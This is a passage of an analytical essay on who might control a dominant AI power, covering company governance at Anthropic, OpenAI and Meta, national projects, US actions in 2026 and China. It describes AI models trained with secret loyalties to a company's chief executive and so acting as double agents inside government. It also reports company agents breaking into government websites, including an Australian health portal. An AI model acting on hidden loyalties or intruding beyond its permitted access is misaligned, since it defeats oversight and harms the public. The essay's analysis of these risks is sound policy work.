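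In another calculation, MacAskill and Hadshar assume that each country has a 20% chance of having a leader who would try to make the project autocratic, and that *n* countries would have to cooperate for the attempt to succeed. The chance of autocracy is then 0.2^*n*, which is 20% for one country and 0.16% for four. They call the model very simplified, and its weak point is the assumption that the countries' risks are independent. If one political movement took power in all four, the risk would stay close to 20%.

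A logarithmic scale also makes the people left out look few. The 750 million are about 9% of humanity, so the final step, which looks small on that scale, adds the other 91%. MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. They also note that even a global democracy would give no vote to future people, animals or digital minds, who probably make up most of the beings with moral status, but that is a weak reason to leave out billions of people who could vote now. Insiders might overlook interests that none of them shared, and even if every decision turned out well, the people left out could fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

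### One power compared with several

Even if outcomes vary more among unipolar worlds than between unipolar and multipolar ones, the number of powers can still be important. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-governed dominant power scores 85 out of 100, a tyrannical one scores 5, and a multipolar world scores 50. If good government and tyranny are equally likely, the average unipolar world scores 45. Changing the number of powers then shifts the average by only 5 points, while changing who governs shifts the score by 80. But if nine in ten dominant powers would be tyrannies, the average unipolar world scores 13. Who governs still makes an 80-point difference, but keeping the world multipolar now raises the average by 37 points. In that case, someone with no influence over who governs should care a great deal about the number of powers.

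Multipolar worlds also vary too much to be given a single score. Three democracies at peace would be very different from three tyrannies that had divided the world between them. As Stein-Perlman put it, if one omnipotent organisation can fail, two nearly omnipotent ones can each fail in the same way, and they can also fight each other. How each power is governed matters in all of these worlds, which strengthens the case for caring about who governs but weakens the claim that it matters especially when there is only one power. cousin_it defends spreading power widely by pointing to India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, on cousin_it's account, stopped with independence. Independence added a state, but it also gave Indians a government that answered to them, so the example supports accountable government at least as well as a larger number of powers.

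Competition can also force good governments to behave badly. cousin_it expects that, among several AI-enabled overlords, those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Herd doubts that such a contest would last long, and thinks that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make people better off than they have ever been. cousin_it replies that competition can use up any amount of resources and that whoever holds back gets taken over. Unless the rivals can settle into stable deterrence or an enforceable agreement, a decent government will have to copy much of what its worst rival does.

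Herd's deeper worry is that multipolar worlds won't stay multipolar. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) he describes many holders of self-improving AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Everyone would be safer if nobody attacked, but the first to attack probably wins. Whoever was most willing to strike would then end up ruling. cousin_it answers that defences improve too, since one person's AI could find a cure for a virus that someone else made in a basement. That may hold for many weapons, but one weapon without a defence could be enough for an attacker to win. The danger is greatest if millions of people hold such systems and smaller if the holders are three or four governments that can watch and deter each other, so a case against the first arrangement isn't automatically a case against the second.

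The argument is therefore strongest if a dominant power is coming anyway, its AI will obey it, and people can still influence who controls it. The number of powers is then settled, and the difference between one ruler and a broad, accountable government is very large. The AI's obedience matters because without it no human governor would decide anything. The argument is weakest while the number of powers is still open and the likeliest dominant power is a small group, because preserving several powers may be the most practical way to avoid a bad governor.

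## Control by the leaders of one company

A private company has no army, police or power to tax, so it isn't obvious how its leaders could come to rule anyone. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, briefly describes one way this might happen. The state could come to depend on the company, without the company having to conquer anybody.

### How a supplier could become a ruler

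Cotra begins with defence. AI systems can already find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, so developers need AI to find and patch them in time. She expects the same elsewhere. Auditors may need AI to catch AI-enabled fraud, and police may need it to stop drone assassinations. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's.

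A government can switch between AI suppliers while several are about equally good. Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But she sees a good chance that, in an intelligence explosion, a company slightly ahead when AI catches up with human AI researchers would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's. If that system were Anthropic's model, Claude, people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect them from Claude, because no other AI could do so.

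The company could sell this AI to its government. The police and the military would then rely on one supplier's product, and if the AI was loyal to the chief executive, double agents would in effect staff the government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Selling seems the more plausible route to power, because nobody would have to hide a weapons programme and the government would do most of the installation.

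Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and would be hard to arrange. She is more interested in two legal requirements. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise. Compulsory sale alone would not stop a company from selling everyone a disloyal model, and obedience to the law alone would not stop it from hoarding its AI. A company could also comply with compulsory sale but keep most of the computing power for itself, and selling a very dangerous model would put it in more hands. Both rules need an outside inspector who can tell what a company has trained and what it runs.

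### Would its own government step in?

In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar give the usual reply that the company's own government would use its greater force to stop it first. A company worth a trillion dollars is hard to overlook, and officials wouldn't need better AI to arrest its chief executive or cut the power to a data centre.

Governments already apply milder pressure. Earlier in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Officials are evidently willing to act against a leading American AI company. But Anthropic still listed its shares in November at a value of about $2 trillion, so the sanctions fell far short of a government takeover.

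The reply is convincing only if the government acts before its forces depend on the company's AI. In Cotra's account, they would come to run on that AI, and the company's strongest model might be one that no official had seen. A government that waited for proof of danger could therefore act too late. To act early, it would have to seize a law-abiding company on the basis of a forecast, perhaps while racing a foreign rival that the company was helping it to beat. Slower AI progress would make this choice easier.

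Government intervention would also change who controlled the AI without making control broader. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to step in if a private project comes first, and they worry that the result would be a government project set up hastily and without other countries. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch deciding what the AI is aligned to, is much more likely than her scenario. Even then, the company's leaders would have made many of the early choices, including what the model's specification contained when the government stepped in.

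### The chain of control inside a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the business through the staff, some of whom write the model specification and train the model to follow it. Changes to the company's charter, such as to its rules on issuing shares, normally need the approval of both directors and shareholders. Although the specification is the document that would matter most in a dominant power, management can change it without asking either group, because the change is an ordinary business decision.

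Anthropic's specification is Claude's constitution. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reports that Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help update it. Anthropic alone decided what to do with their answers, and the newsletter calls such consultation little more than market research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. Written rules also constrain a model only if its training follows them, and an insider who can alter the training might give the model a secret loyalty that isn't in any document.

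Company law deals mainly with relations among investors, directors and managers. Investors can vote, sue, and sell their shares if they dislike the management. People living under a dominant company would have no such exit, and most would have no vote. The law protects outsiders mainly by making companies pay for the harm they do. But shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

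Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. Directors may therefore turn down a profitable but dangerous product, but the public has no legal right to make them do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests.

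MacAskill and Hadshar add that nobody has ever tested corporate governance as a check on political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders, or ignore both once he controlled the AI. Even if he did none of these, the largest shareholders would still hold power, and they are probably a small fraction of society.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders can therefore direct a majority in those votes. The seven together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so four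 would own roughly 6%.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its five trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can choose directors who would. This works only if the trustees fill the board seats they control, and one of the four was vacant in early October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If the remaining six directors had split evenly, the rules then in force would have given the chief executive the casting vote.

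People have disputed for years who holds the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to account. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a check that lets a large enough majority of stockholders act against the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that investors could use such a power to override the trust whenever it became inconvenient. Insiders have mattered more since the company's listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate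 governance rather than AI safety.

The founders can lose their power if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the company cancels the Class F share and the special employee shares without payment. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. But the process takes about a year and a half, which is a long time if AI progress is fast enough to make one company dominant.

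OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a profit-making subsidiary under its board. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and the right to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. This gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which fills only four board seats. But largely the same people sat on the foundation's and the corporation's boards after the restructuring, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

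Meta has a simpler arrangement. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chair and chief executive, holds shares with ten votes each. They give him around three-fifths of the votes with well under a fifth of the equity, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes to those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies, but Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves and cannot elect most of the board.

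| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four; the founders' share decides the other three | The OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes |
| Who could replace directors against the chief executive's wishes | The trust, for its four seats | The foundation | Nobody |
| What other shareholders can do | Vote, but not win without the founders | Not choose the directors | Vote, but not win without Zuckerberg |
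| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | Not yet | 2012 |

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 brought in many new owners but did not give them control. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, with one vote per share. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected a third. The founders' share now carries a majority in elections for every seat that the trust doesn't fill, so the sale left the founders with a firmer hold than before. Outsiders gained information, including about 94 pages on the company's risks. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June, but Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had not decided on timing, and the Khaleej Times report mentions 2027. A listing open to buyers worldwide might spread ownership more widely,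 but it would spread very little control if the shares were like Anthropic's.

### The 2017 emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders argued about this problem in 2017, long before they had anything close to AGI. They were discussing a profit-making company, and Elon Musk, then their main funder, wanted to start with control of it. He said his control would soon fade as the board grew to 12 people, or perhaps 16 if the board really ended up deciding the fate of the world. That September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied to Musk and Sam Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. Their emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

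Sutskever wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI, even though Musk had said he didn't want such control. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever shared that fear and concluded that OpenAI should not create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk ended the negotiation and left OpenAI's board the following year.

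These emails are poor evidence of anyone's motives, because the people writing them were also bargaining over their own positions. Sutskever's argument is still strong, because it depends on what the rules would let Musk do, not on what he would want. Meta's structure clearly fails by that standard, since one person has the formal right to direct everything. Anthropic's is better, but control is still narrow, because it takes four founders to direct the shareholder vote and four directors to control the board.

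### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which forced the board to reverse its decision. Altman returned within five days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

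The case is the clearest evidence so far that the people with formal control of an AI company can lack actual control. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on the company's survival. Fortune compares the structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board was hard to remove and could take decisions that hurt its owner, Unilever. OpenAI's directors had similar formal protection, but it lasted less than a week.

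Employees who can walk out are a check on a company's leaders, and in other circumstances they might use their leverage to stop a chief executive from seizing power, so it doesn't follow that the board was right and the staff wrong. The staff had leverage because OpenAI needed them. If AI systems did the research, a walkout would harm the company far less, and whoever the AI systems obeyed would have actual control. A board with authority over the AI could then dismiss a popular chief executive without being forced to reinstate them, while a chief executive with that authority could ignore both the board and the staff.

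The 2025 restructuring did not remove the weakness, because the foundation's right to replace directors would not have helped against a mass resignation. Anthropic's rules seem to favour insiders even more. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, founders and employees who united against the trust could legally overrule it without having to threaten to resign.

### The dispute over an old Anthropic slide

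Company leaders might also use their control to hand power to the AI itself. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making to superintelligent systems. According to the article, a slide several years old that had come out in litigation presented Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

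Obsolete gives a fuller wording and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of the co-founders. On the slide, the phrase about a god in a box stood in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world over the next 5, 10 and 15 years. Kaplan could have meant it as a goal, a joke or shorthand for an idea to discuss, so it would be a mistake to treat it as company policy. But his views on rule by AI still matter, because he has one of the seven votes over the founders' share.

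Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have long claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for it. He applied the same argument to government by AI. He also said he had written against AI companies usurping power, which would include a company that took power to give it to an AI.

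He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more autonomy for AI will often save lives. This fits much of what he had said before. In February he had told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide worse than AI would. The distinction is less clear in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, and the essay suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.

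Leaders of rival companies have publicly defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI, and Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused such rivals of repeating slogans without making their products any different. Neither Amodei's denial nor his rivals' statements create a control right, so users and citizens would have no way to hold a company to them if its leaders changed their minds.

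### The case for company control

Company control has advantages, at least before any company becomes dominant. A small executive team can change a model's specification or withdraw a faulty model in a day, whereas a legislature might need a year. Executives also tend to understand the technology, and they work beside the engineers who know where it fails. Amodei's reluctance to give legislatures a say in Claude's constitution is self-interested, but rules that are slow to change could lock in mistakes when the technology is changing quickly.

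Companies also operate under laws made by others, so courts can fine them, regulators can inspect them, and their leaders can go to prison. Companies must persuade customers to pay and suppliers to deliver, and one that needs as much as Anthropic does cannot yet defy everyone else. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

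Competition limits what a company can do to its customers, but it also pushes companies towards an intelligence explosion that could end the competition. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

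All of these limits would weaken as a company approached dominance. Customers can't switch when no other product is nearly as good, and courts can't restrain a company whose AI the police and the army depend on. Speed would also become dangerous, because a handful of people could make an irreversible decision before anyone objected. The arguments for company control therefore mostly support letting companies build AI while stronger institutions supervise them, and give little reason to let one company's leaders govern a dominant power.

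Amodei has not asked for that. In an interview with CBS in September 2026, he said he was willing to accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, though arranging it would be "the work of years". *Obsolete* objects that he also thinks AI of the relevant strength could arrive as soon as 2027, so oversight on his schedule might come too late. He wanted several governments involved because he thought a single one could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. A government might find it easier, because it would already have the army, the police and the courts, which a company's leaders would first have to win over.

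## Control by one national government

"National control" of AI can mean that a government builds the AI itself (possibly in secret), nationalises a company that already has it, steers private companies through contracts, licences and emergency powers, or only regulates them, for example with a safety law. Who instructs the AI depends on which of these the government chooses.

### Who would give the orders

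The usual model for a state-run project is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves ran it for the army under the secretary of war, who answered to the president, and companies such as DuPont built and operated plants to the army's requirements. An AI project like this could still employ today's AI companies, but as contractors. Officials would write the model specification, and the president would have the final say on it. Secrecy could keep nearly everyone else out. Congress funded the bomb although very few of its members knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government was publicly known to operate a frontier AGI effort.

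In a nationalisation, the government takes over an organisation that already works. Truman tried this in April 1952, when he had his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills under his direction. A nationalised AI company might likewise keep the same researchers training the same models, while an official could overrule the chief executive on the specification. The Supreme Court ended the steel seizure within two months because Congress had not authorised it. A president would therefore probably need a new law to nationalise an AI company, or a court willing to find that an existing one was enough.

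Under soft nationalisation, a government gains much of an owner's control over a company without owning it. The US government can use a defence contract to settle what the military's version of a model may refuse to do, export licences to decide which foreigners can use the company's models, and the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The company's staff still write the specification, but they know that an official can withhold a contract or a licence. Outsiders may find it very hard to tell who makes the final decisions, because much of the pressure never appears in a written rule.

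Under regulation alone, the company instructs its AI within legal limits. Bostrom describes a host government that can block a product it thinks unsafe, make the company guard against spies, and halt work on more advanced models until they meet safety standards. These are mostly powers to stop things. An official who can forbid a release can't use that power to make the AI spy on an opponent, so regulation gives a bad government less power to abuse. A legislature could also write part of the specification itself, for instance by requiring every model to obey the law, as Cotra suggests. Such requirements would be orders to the AI, but public and general ones.

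### What a government has that a company lacks

Citizens of a democracy can vote out the people in charge or take them to court, as the steel companies did successfully. Most people living under a dominant company could do neither to its founders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts part of this argument and calls for democratic processes to settle choices about frontier AI. Legitimacy also has practical value, because people are more likely to put up with a decision that makes them worse off, such as withdrawing a model they rely on, if it comes from a government they elected.

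Courts are slow, though. The steel case took 55 days from seizure to judgment, which is quick for a constitutional dispute. If AI capability doubled every week, a project that a president had seized unlawfully would be about 230 times as capable by the time a court ruled against the seizure 55 days later.

Governments also have long experience in controlling force. In democracies, elected civilians command the army, legislatures vote its budget, and soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. No company has comparable rules or the habit of following them. But the American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and a government that treated superintelligence as a weapon might well copy that arrangement. A soldier's duty to refuse is also useful only while soldiers do the work, so an AI that replaced them would need an equivalent duty in its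 specification.

The case that government control would improve security is fairly strong. OpenAI's blueprint lists government assets that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), expects more government involvement to improve security, but suggests that adding more countries could make security harder. Even so, the Manhattan Project, which the US government ran, failed to keep its central secret. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium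 bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. A government may be better than a company at keeping out thieves, but its project would still employ thousands of people, some of whom might leak its secrets.

A single project could also end the race between domestic companies, which would leave more time to check each model before training the next, but it would not slow foreign competitors.

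### The rest of the world

By Bostrom's figures, even a democratic American project would leave out 96% of humanity, who account for 74% of the world economy, or 85% after adjusting for differences in purchasing power. Many of the excluded countries are therefore rich enough to resist.

Besides the chip embargoes, safety shortcuts and military threats in MacAskill and Hadshar's note, Forethought lists some milder ways for other countries to put pressure on the United States. They could threaten to supply chipmaking equipment to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI, or close their markets to it. Most of these threats are believable only if governments think superintelligence is close, because a country that expects to lose all its power will take risks that it would never take in a trade dispute. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something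 like electricity or the internet, which would also make drastic threats from abroad less plausible.

Private American companies could provoke the same fears, especially if foreigners assume that Washington will use whatever the companies build. A state project would confirm that assumption and remove some reassurances, such as the chance for foreigners to buy shares. But it would also give rivals a single party to negotiate with, and a government, unlike a company, can sign an arms-control treaty. The danger of an attack therefore depends on whether the project comes with a credible offer to the countries outside it. A secret crash programme would be the worst version, because foreign governments would have to guess at its progress and purpose.

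### The executive at the centre

Within the country, a national project would mostly strengthen the executive branch. Presidents and prime ministers command the armed forces and intelligence services, and they can act within hours. A legislature can refuse funding or change the law, but it needs information and a majority to do so, and secrecy makes both harder to get. A head of government who controlled the AI could use it to remove the remaining checks on their power. MacAskill prefers an international project to an American one mainly because it would limit any single country's power and so reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship.

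The American elections of November 2026 were a mild test of how much voters can change. Wiblin reports that the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and he ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

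An election changed the legislature but left in place the officials with day-to-day authority over AI. Wiblin thinks Congress could still do a good deal. It could attach AI measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, hold up nominees for senior posts, and question company staff under oath. Questioning staff may matter most for control, because legislators can't supervise a project whose models and test results they have never seen. Wiblin expects that binding rules on the scale he thinks necessary would take another shock at least as alarming as the AI hacks of 2026.

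### What Washington did in 2026

In 2026 the US government mostly improvised ways to influence private frontier AI companies, and it did not build or nationalise one. Some of its informal steps had more effect than its formal ones.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose some of those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough for the scheme, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that its section on the scheme does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for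 releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a mandatory export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

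OpenAI then delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI could formally have refused, but the government considered the model about as capable as Mythos, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, officials were deciding who could use a new model. Altman said publicly that he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked the government picking the customers.

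The government could use these powers to stop a release, but it was not directing GPT-5.6's behavior. The Defense Department came closer to that kind of control in its dispute with Anthropic. Besides Hegseth's sanctions, the dispute involved a demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government, and cousin_it cited this demand against Herd. A customer who can insist on such a change has gained some control over the specification without owning a share of the company. TechCentral reported in late June that Anthropic was still in a legal and regulatory battle with the government.

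In early August, officials met the leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion over frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the rules. Voters can't judge rules they haven't read, and a company that wasn't at the meeting can't easily follow them, though secrecy may be sensible for the details of a hacking test.

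The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promised technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no common auditor and the accord creates no new legal duty, though its text leaves open turning the promises into law later.

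The audit reports go to the companies' own directors. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions under the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but didn't name any. At Meta, even the members of an independent board committee would owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

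On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the Force's remit is broader than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It does not train models. Under its charter, it is to review risks and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

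The Force adopted that charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification but announced no penalty for it.

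Such a system would fill a gap. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but told Australia only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI had also missed its agents' intrusions into the websites of two American agencies; outside researchers discovered them. A company can't report an incident it has missed, so officials would need some way to detect incidents themselves.

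The Justice Department announced its own task force in November, to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions and to deal with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that prosecutors should, if asked, notify the task force when they want to open an AI case and before they seek charges. This could stop offices from working against each other, but it could also let a few political appointees learn early about a case against a company the president favours.

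| Step in 2026 | What it let the government do | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Examine powerful models before release | Yes |
| Export-control order, 12 June | Cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models | No |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June | Approve customers one by one | Formally yes |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing new; the audits go to company boards | Yes |
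| Super Intelligence Force, October | Study risks, plan incident reports, advise the president | No new duties announced |
| Justice Department task force, November | Coordinate cases under existing law | Not if prosecuted |

### Planning for an intervention that may come anyway

Defenders of a government role can answer many of these objections by arguing that governments will step in regardless. A plan made in advance could settle who writes the specification, which decisions need the legislature's consent, who can inspect the models, and when the emergency powers expire. If the government had to act quickly without a plan, the officials closest to the president would probably decide all this themselves.

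The events of June support the reply. OpenAI's instructions came from the White House and Anthropic's from the Commerce Department, and companies were unsure which agency was in charge. Gold quotes Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, calling the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Carson accepted that the government may recall a dangerous model but wanted it to do so transparently and fairly. Wiblin also wants people to draft good legislation before the next disaster. He expects that willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater after it, but that the typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI.

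But it doesn't follow that a government should plan a national project. The US government intervened in 2026 by restricting access, and it repeatedly declined to claim broader powers. That experience is a reason to write clear rules for inspections, recalls and appeals. A ready-made plan for nationalisation is risky because it would be available to whichever government was in office at the time, including one that its designers would never have trusted with it.

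Bostrom, by contrast, wants governments to make it as hard as they legally can to expropriate an AGI company, and to commit not to nationalise it. If intervention is inevitable, such commitments will fail when they matter most. But governments sometimes keep costly promises to investors, and partial commitments may at least slow a seizure enough for courts and legislators to respond.

### Party and state in China

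China has large private AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, so formally it too has company control under regulation. But its laws give the authorities far more power over companies than US laws do. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The government's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese regulators can therefore shape what a model may tell the public before its release, whereas Trump's June order expressly avoided a permit system.

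A company's founders still make many of its day-to-day decisions, and officials may understand little about the models it is training. But the founders can't count on winning a serious conflict with the government. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the country's financial regulators shortly before.

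Nationalising a Chinese AI company would change less than nationalising an American one. American steelmakers once defeated a president in court, while Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership. The party also commands the army directly, so final authority in China lies with the party's top leadership, above all its general secretary, Xi Jinping, rather than with the government.

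Population is a poor measure of how widely a country shares control. China has about 17% of the world's people, four times the American share, so a Chinese national project would nominally exclude fewer people than an American one. But China's 1.4 billion citizens could not vote out the leaders who instructed the AI. Only a contest within the Communist Party's leadership could remove those leaders.

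## How a few people could take over a company or a state

Even leaders whom no voter or court can remove have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, and when enough of them do, formal authority gives a leader little control. People with no formal authority can also take control if soldiers and officials start obeying them instead, which is the aim of a coup.

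In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin with a brigade and declared a new German government. The elected ministers fled, but workers began a general strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions and the central bank would not give him money, so he gave up after four days. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. Although Yoon, unlike Kapp, held a legal office, both failed because too few people did what they asked.

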